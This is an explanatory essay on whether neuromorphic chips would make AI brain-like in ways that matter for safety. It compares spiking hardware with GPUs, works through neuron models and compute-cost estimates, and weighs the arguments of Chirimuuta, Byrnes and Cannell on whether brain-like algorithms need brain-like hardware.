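# Would Neuromorphic Hardware Make AI Brain-Like in Ways That Matter for Safety?

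## What neuromorphic hardware is and what brain-like could mean

Neuromorphic hardware consists of computer chips whose circuits imitate features of nervous systems. Most of these chips send signals as brief pulses called spikes, do work only when a spike arrives, and keep memory beside the circuits that compute. Engineers build them mainly to save energy. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, writes that the human brain uses about 20 watts, roughly as much as a lightbulb.

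Another question, which matters for AI safety, is whether a machine with brain-like circuits would also have a more brain-like mind. Such a mind might have something like human motives, and people might find it easier or harder to understand and control than current AI systems, most of which run on graphics processing units (GPUs). If brain-like algorithms run equally well on a GPU, the choice of chip affects electricity costs and perhaps little else.

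There is some reason to expect the hardware to matter. Oliver Rhodes, a Manchester researcher interviewed in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), likened the brain's neural system to an algorithm that evolved over millions of years together with the cells and wiring that run it, so that each suits the other. He also said that keeping memory close to computation constrains which algorithms a machine can run. One could argue from these remarks that a chip with the brain's constraints might lead its designers towards the brain's solutions.

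Leugering (2024), in *Neuromorphic engineering*, arrives at a similar idea through the history of AI. GPUs are very good at multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, and deep learning developed around that strength. They are poorly suited to sparse activity, irregular wiring, heavy feedback and constantly changing connections, all of which some neuroscientists consider essential to the brain. Leugering suggests that hardware that handled these well might bring about a kind of intelligence "more like our own". He offers this as a hope in his closing sentence and does not argue for it at length.

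One worry about such reasoning is that a chip can copy the wrong features of the brain. Physics World's *Are neuromorphic systems the future of high-performance computing?*, which reports a debate among four experts, makes the comparison with aeroplanes, which have wings like birds but jet engines that are nothing like flapping muscles. Similarly, a chip might copy the brain's spikes but leave out whatever makes people curious, kind or ambitious.

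### One word, two meanings

Part of the confusion comes from the word "neuromorphic", which in its early sense describes hardware. Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech, introduced the word in the 1980s, according to *2D Materials Powering Neuromorphic Intelligence*, and early work under that name dealt with analog circuits that replicated the behaviour of neurons.

Writers on AI safety use "neuromorphic" in a different sense. An entry on LessWrong, a forum that has long hosted writing on AI risk, defines neuromorphic AI as AI that copies most of its functionality from the human brain. The entry rates this as more dangerous than either whole brain emulation or AI designed from scratch. Whole brain emulation, a high-fidelity simulation of a human brain, would carry over human values, while the cleaner structure of AI designed from scratch might allow theoretical guarantees. Neuromorphic AI would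 offer neither advantage, since its makers might understand its workings only well enough to simulate them on a computer.

That argument involves no special chip. The entry assumes simulation on a computer, and its concern is that people will copy a design without understanding it. So neuromorphic AI could run on GPUs, and a neuromorphic chip could run a photo-sorting network that doesn't resemble a human mind in any interesting way. *Nanoscale exchange-bias magnetic tunnel junctions enabled memristive synapse and leaky-integrate-fire neuron* proposes new components for spiking neural networks, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses instead of continuous values, but acknowledges that these networks still run mainly on ordinary processors and GPUs.

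The same neural network had run on different kinds of machine before anyone used the word "neuromorphic". Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, learned to recognise ten digits. According to Leugering, Rosenblatt first simulated it on an IBM mainframe and then built a hardware version in which thousands of electric motors adjusted the connection strengths.

*A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) uses "neuromorphic AI" in another sense, for algorithms designed to run on neuromorphic chips. This definition describes where a program runs and gives very little information about how human-like it is. When news reports describe progress in "neuromorphic AI", it is therefore worth checking which of these things has progressed.

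### Spikes, events and local memory

A biological neuron receives signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses, and it fires a spike when their combined effect crosses a threshold. Because a neuron's spikes all have about the same shape, they carry information through whether and when they occur, as Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models* explains. Timing can carry a lot of information. Leugering cites estimates that some cells in the retina convey up to 7 bits in a single spike.

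Not everyone agrees that engineers should want this. In the debate that Physics World covered, Bill Dally, a chief scientist at the GPU maker Nvidia, objected that spikes represent numbers inefficiently. He has a point, because a conventional chip stores a value such as 0.8137 directly, while a spiking chip needs either many spikes or one very well-timed spike to convey it. Spikes are useful when signals are rare and their timing matters.

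Event-driven operation saves work because spikes are rare. The machines that Rhodes described to Scallan put their processors to sleep while no spikes come in. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons with 1,000 outgoing connections each, or 1,000,000 connections in total, and 1% of the neurons fire in a given time step. For each of the ten neurons that fire, an event-driven chip follows its 1,000 connections and adds each connection's strength to the running total of the neuron at the other end, which comes to 10,000 additions.

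A program that processes every connection multiplies each of the 1,000,000 strengths by the sender's output, which is 1 if the sender fired and 0 if it did not, and adds up the products for each receiving neuron. That takes 1,000,000 multiply-adds, but 990,000 of the products are zero and the other 10,000 equal the connection strengths. The event-driven chip gets the same totals by adding only those 10,000 strengths, which is a hundredth of the work. This advantage shrinks as activity rises, to only twofold when half the neurons fire, and both machines must also update the 1,000 neurons' voltages. Skipping multiplications by zero saves energy and time but does not by itself change what the network does.

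The remaining feature, memory beside computation, is meant to reduce the energy used to move data, which has come to dominate energy use in ordinary computers because they store data in one place and process it in another. By Leugering's figures, fetching a byte from memory outside the chip takes about a thousand times more energy than an addition. The brain has no separate store, because its memories lie in the strengths of connections throughout the tissue that does the processing. But it still uses a lot of energy for communication. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) cites an estimate that the grey matter of the cortex uses about 1.67 watts to move signals and about 0.05 watts to compute.

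### Digital, mixed-signal and memristive chips

Some neuromorphic chips imitate the brain at a lower physical level than others. A digital chip such as Intel's Loihi 2 represents a neuron's voltage as a number and updates it by arithmetic, as any computer would. Its brain-like feature is its arrangement of many small cores, each with its own memory, that exchange spikes.

BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, is a mixed-signal chip, meaning it has both analog and digital parts. Analog circuits compute with continuous physical quantities, so the neuron's voltage is an actual voltage on a capacitor. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) describes a single chip with 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapse circuits, which run about 1,000 times faster than their biological counterparts. Spikes travel digitally, each as a small data package carrying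 the address of the neuron that fired, according to *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024).

Memristive chips go further and do arithmetic in the memory itself. *Toward a Theoretical Roadmap for Organic Memristive Materials* (2025) defines a memristor as a component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. It can therefore store a connection strength as a conductance (the ease with which current flows). When a voltage is applied, the current equals voltage times conductance by Ohm's law, so the memristor performs a multiplication. When several memristors are joined to one wire, their currents add by Kirchhoff's law. If inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts pass through conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens, the wire carries 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 microamperes, which is a weighted sum computed without moving any stored number.

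IBM's research chip HERMES works this way, with 64 cores of phase-change memory, a material that conducts well when crystalline and badly when disordered. Katti and colleagues file it under mixed-signal, which is also right, since the categories overlap. Their comparison puts one chip of each kind beside Nvidia's H100, a GPU for data centres:

| Chip | Kind | Operations per second per watt | Operations per second | Power |
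|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Digital | 15 trillion | 33.9 trillion | 2.26 W |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Mixed-signal | 9.29 billion | 52 billion | 5.6 W |
| HERMES | Memristive | 2.48 to 9.76 trillion, depending on precision | 16.1 to 63.1 trillion | 6.49 W |
| H100 | GPU | 5.65 trillion | 3,958 trillion | 700 W |

The rows count slightly different kinds of operation, so small differences between them mean little. But Loihi 2 is less than three times as efficient as the GPU, far short of the hundredfold saving in the arithmetic above. The chip can achieve that larger saving only on problems where most neurons stay silent.

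A neuromorphic chip does not have to run a brain-like algorithm. Memristive chips compute weighted sums, a basic operation in ordinary deep learning, so they can run conventional networks. Users of BrainScaleS-2 can switch off spiking and the leak current, which turns its neurons into simple integrators.

### One neuron on two machines

Most spiking networks use a simplified neuron called the leaky integrate-and-fire model. It treats the cell membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, with a resistor beside it, through which the charge slowly leaks away. The voltage V then obeys

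τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

Here I is the input current, R the resistance, V_rest the voltage at which the neuron settles without input, and τ (tau) the time constant, which sets how quickly the effect of past input fades. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back to rest, and the second pushes it up. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage drops to a reset value.

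Suppose that τ is 20 milliseconds, that the input is strong enough to hold the voltage 20 millivolts above rest if the neuron never fired (so R I = 20), and that the threshold lies 15 millivolts above rest. Starting from rest, the voltage climbs as

V − V_rest = 20 (1 − e^(−t/20))

with t in milliseconds. The neuron fires when this reaches 15. That requires e^(−t/20) = 1/4, so t = 20 ln 4, or 27.7 milliseconds. Heeger (2000), in *Integrate and Fire Model of Spike Generation*, gives a general formula for the time to a spike under constant input, and it yields the same number. With R I below 15 the voltage would level off under the threshold and the neuron would stay silent for ever.

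A GPU has to advance the equation in discrete time steps rather than let a voltage rise smoothly. The simplest way is the Euler method, which the online course Neuromatch teaches for this neuron. It calculates the rate of change at the start of each step and applies it for the whole step. With steps of 1 millisecond, each step raises the voltage by one twentieth of its remaining distance from 20 millivolts. The voltage goes to 1.00 millivolts, then 1.95, and reaches 14.99 at step 27, just below the threshold. At step 28 it reaches 15.24 and the program registers a spike, about 0.3 milliseconds late. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds bring the spike to 27.7 milliseconds but require ten times as many updates.

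*Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020) describes designing an analog chip as implementing a physical system instead of integrating the equations numerically. The capacitor charges continuously, without time steps. At 1,000 times biological speed, the same spike would come after about 28 microseconds. But physical components are imprecise in their own way. In *Neuromorphic Navigation in Static and Dynamic Environments with Dual-Timescale Neuron-Astrocyte Memory* (2026), researchers ran a simulated agent's synapses on a memristor chip, and the analog multiplication introduced errors that the software version did not have.

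Both machines therefore approximate the same equation with a small error. A GPU user can reduce the error by using smaller time steps, which takes more computation. On an analog chip, the error comes from the components, so the user has to accept it or train the network to compensate. An error of a third of a millisecond may have no overall effect in a large network, or it may make some neurons fire early. Only experiments on whole networks can determine which happens.

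### Where brain-likeness could lie

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in *Vision* (1982) that an information-processing system should be described at three separate levels: what it computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical form that carries out the algorithm. For the neuron just described, the task is to signal that an input has been strong for long enough. The algorithm is a leaky sum with a threshold and a reset. The physical form, or substrate, may be a cell membrane, a capacitor or the memory of a GPU.

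Spikes cause confusion because they appear at two of the levels. A voltage pulse on a wire is a physical event. The rule that a unit communicates only through all-or-nothing events at particular moments is part of an algorithm, and a GPU can follow that rule without producing any such pulse. People who call a chip brain-like usually mean that it produces these pulses, while people who call a network brain-like usually mean that it follows the rule.

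Learning rules are part of the algorithm, since they determine how connection strengths change with experience. Hardware can still make one rule more efficient to run than another. Chips with distributed memory suit rules that use only signals already present at the synapse, but not rules that need information from the whole network. This often doesn't matter in practice, because most neuromorphic processors use connection strengths already trained on GPUs or other conventional machines, as Katti and colleagues report.

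Rewards belong to the highest level of description, which covers what a system computes and why. They determine what counts as success for a learner, although the brain needs particular circuits and algorithms to compute them. Two machines could have the same spiking hardware and learning rules, yet one could learn to seek company and the other electricity because their rewards differed.

On this ordering, the step from chip to mind looks longer than the shared vocabulary suggests. An argument that a neuromorphic chip would give a machine human-like motives goes from the bottom level to the top, so it also has to explain the middle level: which algorithms the chip favours, and why those algorithms would come with human rewards.

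### Four properties and three claims

"Brain-like" is too vague to be much use in judging safety, so it helps to ask about particular properties, such as whether a system has drives. A drive is a built-in source of reward or aversion that shapes what a learning system comes to want. Hunger is a drive, and on many accounts the human wish for approval is too. Drives matter because a system could learn as well as a person and still care about nothing that people care about.

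Interpretability is the degree to which people can work out from a system's internal states why it does what it does. Controllability covers whether operators can copy the system, reset it to an earlier state, and count on it to stay as it was when they tested it. A digital network is easy to copy and reset because it is a file of numbers. Analog components that vary from chip to chip make exact copying harder, and a chip that keeps learning in use may drift from the behavior its testers saw. Robustness means that the system keeps behaving properly when its inputs are unfamiliar or chosen to fool it. A machine might resemble the brain in only one of these respects, and the resemblance could be undesirable, since brains are hard to interpret and impossible to copy.

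The suspicion that neuromorphic hardware will make AI brain-like bundles together three claims, which need different evidence.

The necessity claim holds that brain-like AI requires neuromorphic hardware. In *Neuromorphic Computing*, an overview in a student journal, Jung, Kalcher and colleagues (2023) come close to asserting this when they write that mimicking the brain in software also needs hardware whose mechanisms match the brain's. But they also note that GPUs have been the main machines for spiking networks, so "needs" can hardly mean that the software won't run on anything else. A more defensible version of the claim is that brain-like AI would cost too much to run at scale on other hardware. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta uses "practical medium independence" to describe a system whose full function people could feasibly reproduce in a fundamentally different material, which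 is a stricter condition than being reproducible in principle. The necessity claim also depends on what "brain-like" means. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes, for example, defines brain-like AGI by the algorithmic ingredients behind human intelligence, whatever hardware they run on.

The more modest shaping claim is that brain-like algorithms can run on GPUs, but the hardware still affects what a system learns. A weak form of this is hardly controversial, because designers choose algorithms that suit their machines. Rhodes's remark about constraints implies no more than that. In the strong form, the same network, trained with the same learning rule and data, would learn or do something importantly different on a different chip. Controlled comparisons can test this strong form.

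The motives claim is that neuromorphic hardware brings human-like drives. The other two claims could both be true without supporting it much. Even if only neuromorphic chips could run the brain's learning algorithm at a tolerable cost, somebody would still have to decide what the system found rewarding, and could choose something no human has ever found rewarding. Conversely, engineers who understood human drives well enough might write them into a program for GPUs. The hazard in the LessWrong entry is that builders copy enough of the brain to get its abilities but only some of its values, or none.

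## Arguments about whether brain-like algorithms need brain-like hardware

Both sides agree that an ordinary computer can run a spiking neural network. They disagree about whether it could affordably run one that matches a brain.

### What simulation settles

Wolfgang Maass, a computer scientist at Graz University of Technology, gave spiking networks a formal definition so that he could compare them with other neural networks. Maass (1997), in *Networks of Spiking Neurons*, defines the potential of a neuron v at time t as

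P_v(t) = Σ_u Σ_s w_uv ε_uv(t − s)

The first sum runs over the neurons u that connect to v, and the second over the times s at which each has fired. The weight w_uv is the strength of the connection, and the response function ε_uv describes how the effect of one spike rises and fades. Neuron v fires when its potential reaches a threshold.

Every step here is an addition, a multiplication or a comparison, so a digital machine can carry it out, and finer time steps can make the error as small as needed. In the simplest version Maass considers, the response functions are flat steps. The potential then changes only at moments a program can calculate, so the program can jump from one to the next without any time-step error.

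Noise makes little difference here. Maass cites experiments in which isolated neurons repeatedly received the same current but fired after a slightly different delay each time. He therefore also defines a noisy version, in which the gap between potential and threshold determines only the probability of a spike. A GPU can run that version with pseudo-random numbers. It won't reproduce a particular brain's exact spikes, but that brain wouldn't repeat them exactly either.

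Maass was mainly interested in what networks gain by using the timing of spikes. People can classify a visual pattern in about 100 milliseconds, although the signal passes through at least ten synaptic stages. The neurons involved usually fire fewer than 100 times a second, so estimating one neuron's firing rate would take at least 20 milliseconds, and ten stages would take at least 200. Maass concluded that the brain probably doesn't rely on firing rates for such quick work, and pointed to evidence that many nervous systems use the timing of single spikes.

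One of his examples is coincidence detection, in which a network receives two rows of bits, say three in each, and has to report whether both rows have a 1 in the same position. A single spiking neuron can do this. All inputs that equal 1 fire at the same moment, and the connections can delay their spikes by 1 millisecond for the first position, 4 for the second and 7 for the third. Suppose each spike raises the neuron's potential by 1 unit for 2 milliseconds, and the threshold for firing is 1.5. Two spikes from the same position arrive together and raise the potential to 2, so the neuron fires. Spikes from different positions arrive at least 3 milliseconds apart, so the potential never exceeds 1 and the neuron doesn't fire.

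A conventional threshold unit, which adds up its weighted inputs without regard to timing, can't do this alone. Suppose its weights for the first two positions are a₁ and a₂ in the top row, and b₁ and b₂ in the bottom row. For the unit to fire when positions match, a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂ must each reach the threshold. For it not to fire when they don't match, a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁ must each fall short. The first pair of sums would then have a larger total than the second, but both totals are a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, so no choice of weights works.

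Maass found that, for one biologically relevant function, a single spiking neuron does what would take hundreds of hidden units in a network of sigmoidal units, whose outputs vary smoothly as in ordinary deep learning. Sigmoidal networks have no comparable advantage, because a small spiking network can compute anything that a small sigmoidal network can. *Fast Sigmoidal Networks via Spiking Neurons* (Maass, 1997) adds that networks of noisy spiking neurons can approximate any given continuous function of several variables. Sigmoidal networks can do this too, so the difference is in how many units each kind needs.

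These theorems compare models of networks, not the chips that run them, so they don't favour neuromorphic hardware. A GPU isn't restricted to weighted sums. It can solve the coincidence problem by checking each position in turn, or it can simulate the spiking neuron, including its delays. If spike timing lets a network use fewer neurons, a GPU simulation of that network also needs fewer. The simulation may well take more time and energy, because the GPU has to keep track of arrival times that a physical wire would produce automatically.

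Equivalence in principle leaves open practical questions such as speed and energy use. A simulation that took a century to produce one second of activity would still be equivalent, as would one that used up a country's electricity.

### Chirimuuta's two conditions

Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, argues that philosophers of mind have given far too little attention to the practical limits that hardware places on computation. She starts from medium independence, a term John Haugeland used in 1985 for the fact that the same formal system can run in many materials. This is true of formal systems by definition, but she points out that nobody could build one of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word.

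So she proposes a stricter test. What a system can do is practically medium independent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. There is a formal description of the system that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material.
2. That description is rich enough to account for all the capacities that researchers have found the system to have.

Silicon counts as "fundamentally different" from living cells. "Feasibly" means with resources people could reasonably expect to have, leaving aside speculation about future technology. For the brain, she counts only cognitive capacities, so a silicon version would not have to maintain cell membranes.

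Digital computers pass this test, and she thinks most analog computers do too. One old analog device calculates integrals with a metal disc, and a rigid plastic disc would work just as well. Quantum computers probably fail the test, since no classical machine could feasibly match their speed.

In Chirimuuta's view, the brain also fails, because no single description of it meets both conditions. Existing neural network models, including spiking ones, need little enough computation to run on silicon, but they roughly follow the brain's electrical signals and leave out its chemistry. "Neurons are so much more than just nodes," the neurobiologist Mac Shine says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). When a spike reaches the end of a nerve fibre, it usually releases neurotransmitters, molecules that cross the gap to the next cell. Their effects depend on the shapes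 of particular proteins. Chirimuuta adds that chemical processes govern how connections change with experience, and that the models, which don't represent those processes, learn at very different rates from animals.

A description that included the molecules might satisfy the second condition, but it would then have trouble meeting the first. Chirimuuta relies here on a 2022 paper by the philosopher Rosa Cao, which documents a wide range of molecular interactions that matter for cognition. Some involve glia, brain cells that researchers have tended to neglect because they are not electrically excitable. Each neuron also has a set of chemical sensors. Simulations of such processes exist, but according to Cao, they use too much computing power to scale up feasibly even to the circuit behind one cognitive task.

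### The argument from evolution

Neuroscientists disagree about how much molecular detail a model can omit before it loses the brain's abilities. Chirimuuta acknowledges this but gives a general argument that a model can't omit much.

The argument begins with the physical resources needed to carry information. Suppose someone signals with one arm. If the code uses only two positions, up and down, each signal carries one bit. If an observer can tell sixteen angles apart, each signal can carry four bits. The second code carries more information with the same arm because it uses more of the arm's possible positions. For the same reason, it is harder to transfer to other equipment, such as a lamp that can only be on or off.

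Neurons take a lot of resources to build and maintain, and the brain accounts for about 20% of the body's resting energy use. Large nervous systems also help animals survive. Chirimuuta infers that natural selection favoured brains that got as much signalling as possible out of the available materials, including molecular pathways that cells already used for metabolism. She cites Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, who argue that most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy. On their account, the brain uses spikes, which take more energy, only for messages that must travel far or arrive at a precise time.

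A system whose workings people could transfer to another material would have to be wasteful compared with one that depends on its particular material. Most of its physical properties would carry no signals, and it would have to keep them from interfering with the few that did. Computers, for example, need fans and other cooling to keep temperature from disturbing the voltages that represent 0 and 1. Brains did not need to evolve such a design, since no engineer ever needed to reprogram them or move their software to a new machine. Chirimuuta concludes that the brain's abilities depend on its material, and that human-like AGI on digital hardware is not feasible.

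The philosopher Paul Thagard made a related argument in 2022, which she cites as a forerunner of her own. He argued that even if human thought is a kind of computation, running the same computation in another material might require too much energy.

Her conclusion covers only "human-like AGI", by which she means a digital system that approximates the brain's algorithms and thereby achieves the whole suite of human capacities, "including consciousness and understanding". She allows that artificial neural networks may already process information in an alien way that people might want to call intelligence. Such a machine could discover drugs or break into computer networks without being human-like in her sense. Her argument is no reason to think that it would be safe or far off.

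### Defenders of medium independence

Gualtiero Piccinini, one of the philosophers Chirimuuta argues against, holds that cognition is computation and is therefore medium independent. He cites as evidence spikes, which he regards as medium independent, and the success of deep networks as models of the visual system. He and Neal Anderson argue that if similar computations can take place in brains and in artificial networks, researchers can study them largely without regard to the material that carries them out.

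In a 2025 paper that Chirimuuta discusses, Zoe Drayson defends a similar position against the evidence from chemistry. The physical properties of neurons affect how the brain processes information, just as conductivity matters in a computer. But Drayson says that computing is implementing a formal system, and that formal systems don't depend on any particular material.

Chirimuuta first replies that digital computers, unlike brains, were designed to implement formal systems. Neuroscientists make a computational model of a brain area by leaving out most of the area's details, so the model's existence does not prove that the brain carries out the mathematics in it. She also replies that Drayson's point settles little even if it is right. If the brain does implement a formal system, but a silicon copy would need "a data centre the size of Asia", nobody will build the copy.

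This last reply seems right but limited. Drayson could be correct about the nature of computation without telling an engineer anything about the resources it requires. Piccinini's evidence from vision is relevant to practice, however, because it concerns working artificial networks. Chirimuuta would say that these networks reproduce only a few of the visual system's capacities, while the second condition requires all of them.

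### Byrnes's pocket calculator

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, asks how much computing power it would take to run an AGI that could invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. He assumes that somebody already knows how to build it and has spent a few years making it efficient.

Byrnes's central example is multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The processor can multiply them directly in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, as that chip multiplies them. The answer is the same, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude longer because the laptop has to track the states of thousands of transistors and wires. Byrnes thinks that estimating the computation AGI needs from the computation needed to simulate neurons is like estimating the computation multiplication needs from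 the calculator simulation. An engineer who understood how the brain learns could write that learning algorithm in whatever way suits a GPU.

He later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who set out to imitate it perfectly in software struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, whose clock was a thousand times faster. Less faithful programs had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Judged by clock speed alone, perfect imitation took about 120 times as much computing power as a version that most players would have accepted. But the less faithful programs generally needed patches for particular games. This suggests that engineers who leave out detail may find out only case by case which details mattered, a drawback that the calculator example doesn't show.

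Byrnes starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith that estimates the computing power needed to match the brain. He assumes the brain has about 10^14 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 synaptic events per second. Counting one arithmetic operation per event, he gets at most 10^14 operations per second. He considers this a very conservative upper bound, partly because an efficient rewrite might reduce it by another factor of 100, though he admits he doesn't justify that figure.

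Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, performs about 8.3 × 10^13 operations per second, which is close to that bound. Byrnes is 75% confident that a single PC with this card would be enough for human-level AGI at human speed, though he describes all the numbers in the post as rough estimates. Carlsmith's own ranges are wider. They go up to 10^15 synaptic events per second and 100 operations per event, which gives 10^17 operations per second, the throughput of about 1,200 such cards.

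The answer matters for safety because governments might be able to monitor a few giant data centres, but hardly every gaming PC. Byrnes mentions that Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 of these cards by the time he wrote, mostly to individuals.

He is even less worried about electricity. In the discussion below the post, he imagines a silicon machine that needs 1,000 times as much energy as a brain to do the same calculations. The brain uses 20 watts, so the machine would use 20 kilowatts. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $2 an hour, or slightly more with cooling, which he points out is much less than his local minimum wage. An employer would pay that for the work of a competent person, so a thousandfold disadvantage in energy would not prevent brain-like AI from running on conventional chips. This estimate excludes the price of the chips, which could be much larger.

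### An objection about memory

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on brain efficiency and AI hardware, replied that Byrnes had counted the wrong kind of operation. A GPU reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers, and the brain's connections are sparse. Cannell estimated that a dense table covering them would have about 10^15 entries, mostly zeros. Processing it 100 times a second would take 10^17 operations per second, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

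The other difficulty is memory bandwidth. If each operation requires fetching roughly one byte, 10^14 operations per second require 10^14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can fetch about 10^12, so the machine would need about 100 cards. Neuromorphic hardware would largely avoid this problem because its memory is local, which is why Cannell expects it to be the next phase of computing.

Byrnes answers that the brain's 10^14 synapses hold far less information than their number suggests. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, which the PC's graphics card could read through 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes after a commenter reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books, but he said this did not change his overall view. However, 100 gigabytes would not fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he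 had assumed for the card, and reading through them would take a tenth of a second. At the upper end of his revised range, the claim about a single card therefore depends on leaving most of the knowledge in slower storage until it is needed. Byrnes thinks most human memories lie dormant at any given moment, which would help.

Even if Cannell is right, the cost isn't prohibitive. Byrnes notes that eight data-centre GPUs rented for less than $10 an hour in 2023, so 100 would have cost less than $125 an hour. That is too expensive for routine office work, but cheap for the work of a scientist of von Neumann's ability.

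### What six megawatts would pay for

*The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), a March preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives a much larger figure. It estimates that emulating a human brain on silicon would take about 6 megawatts, or 300,000 times the power the brain uses. At Byrnes's electricity price, that would cost $600 an hour.

The calculation starts with 10^14 synaptic operations per second, the number Byrnes also uses. The preprint assigns each operation 60 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an Nvidia H100, which gives 10^14 × 60 × 10^−12 = 6,000 watts. Storing a 4-byte weight for each of 10^14 synapses takes about 400 terabytes, far too much to keep on the chip, so the machine must fetch weights from separate memory, which takes roughly ten times as much energy as the arithmetic. That brings the total to 60 kilowatts. The 6 megawatts in the abstract is the top of a range that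 starts at 60 kilowatts. The preprint says the range depends on how well the memory system is organised, but does not calculate the higher figure.

The preprint's figure for arithmetic also looks too high. It assumes that the H100 performs about 10^13 operations per second, but Cannell, in a passage Byrnes quotes, puts 2022 GPUs at up to 10^15 at low precision. At 700 watts, that faster rate is 0.7 picojoules per operation. Correcting this would hardly change the lower end of the range, because memory access accounts for most of it. At the preprint's figure of 640 picojoules to fetch 8 bytes, 10^14 fetches per second need 64 kilowatts even if the arithmetic uses no energy.

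More importantly, *The Dimensionality Gap* and Byrnes estimate the requirements of different tasks. The preprint considers a machine that stores every synapse of a brain and updates the relevant ones whenever a neuron fires. Byrnes considers a program that does the same useful work by any means, and he expects it to need a small fraction of the 400 terabytes. The preprint explicitly leaves out other routes to AGI, and it allows that current deep learning may not need brain-like hardware at all. Its 6-megawatt estimate therefore can't refute Byrnes's $2 estimate.

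| What the machine reproduces | Source of the estimate | Power | Electricity per hour at $0.10 per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain's algorithm, rewritten for silicon | Byrnes, supposing a machine 1,000 times less efficient than the brain | 20 kW | $2 |
| Every synapse, electrical signals only | *The Dimensionality Gap* | 60 kW to 6 MW | $6 to $600 |
| Electrical and molecular signals | Chirimuuta, drawing on Cao | No figure; she judges it infeasible | No figure |

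### Does an efficient brain need its chemistry?

Chirimuuta's argument from evolution makes it plausible that the brain uses its chemistry for signalling. Her conclusion about AGI also depends on the claim that any description of that chemistry that is practical to compute would lose the abilities in question. There are several reasons to doubt this second claim.

A complicated process can have a simple effect. Hundreds of molecules may take part in strengthening a synapse, yet a single number that goes up or down might capture everything the rest of the brain can detect. Byrnes mentions a proposal that some of the electrical activity in a neuron's branches amounts to little more than ANDs and ORs. A program can replace the chemistry with little computation if much of it is like that, but not if thousands of molecular variables each make their own contribution to thought. We can't infer from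 the need to save energy which is true. Chirimuuta herself cites a 2018 study by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues in which an extremely simplified model of visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

Efficiency also depends on the materials available. Byrnes believes that the whole cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, is a workaround for how slowly signals travel along nerve fibres. An engineer with faster signals could leave it out. Some of the detail that Chirimuuta takes to be part of thinking may exist only because cells are awkward to compute with.

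The brain's tolerance of noise is also evidence against her view, though weaker. If neurons respond a little differently each time to the same current, thought can't depend on every microscopic event happening in exactly the right way. But a system can tolerate random variation in a process and still fail when the process is missing, so noise tolerance doesn't show that the chemistry can be ignored.

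The biggest difficulty is that her second condition covers all known cognitive capacities at once. The brain as a whole could depend on its material even though many of its individual abilities do not. When a person plays chess, for example, the brain presumably uses its chemistry, and nobody has reproduced that person's mind in silicon. Yet Byrnes, following up a remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, estimates that a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play at a superhuman level, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. The abilities that matter most for AI safety include planning, persuasion and scientific research, and her argument doesn't address whether any of those depends on living cells.

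Her best evidence on this point is her claim that brains change their connections chemically and learn at different rates from artificial networks. Byrnes thinks that people's important advantage over AI is the ability to figure out unfamiliar tasks, so the chemistry might matter for the very ability he cares about. He would reply that the advantage comes from a better learning algorithm, which a programmer could write down. Neither has shown what that algorithm would be or what running it would require.

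Nobody has calculated how much computation it would take to simulate both the chemical and the electrical signals in a neural circuit, so the claim that this is infeasible is still a judgement. Chirimuuta acknowledges the gap and suggests that researchers make the estimate, which would show whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or something closer to physical impossibility.

### Is there an algorithm to copy?

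Byrnes's estimate assumes, as he says in his opening lines, that a suitable high-level algorithm exists and that somebody has found it. His 75% is therefore a credence about hardware, given success in software, not a forecast that gaming PCs will run AGI.

The calculator example relies on a similar assumption. Multiplication is easy to separate from the transistors that perform it because engineers designed the calculator to multiply. The Super Nintendo was also designed. Chirimuuta's complaint against Drayson applies here, since nobody designed the brain to carry out a procedure that could be separated from it and run elsewhere. If thought is spread through the cell biology, with no simpler level of description above it, engineers have no procedure to rewrite and can only simulate the brain.

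His count of operations also depends on this. He allows one operation for each spike that crosses a synapse, which treats spikes as the events that matter. If Sterling and Laughlin are right that most signalling in the brain is local chemistry, his count may leave out most of the signalling. He could answer that much of this chemistry is housekeeping, or that it does nothing a simpler rule couldn't do. But then his estimate depends on that view of the brain and can't be used to support it.

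Byrnes lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses to save computation, and will make up for it with brute force. That would still produce AGI on conventional chips, but using more computation. His position could also hold if the brain turned out to have no clean algorithm of its own, provided that some other algorithm has the same abilities. It is doubtful whether anyone should then call the result "brain-like".

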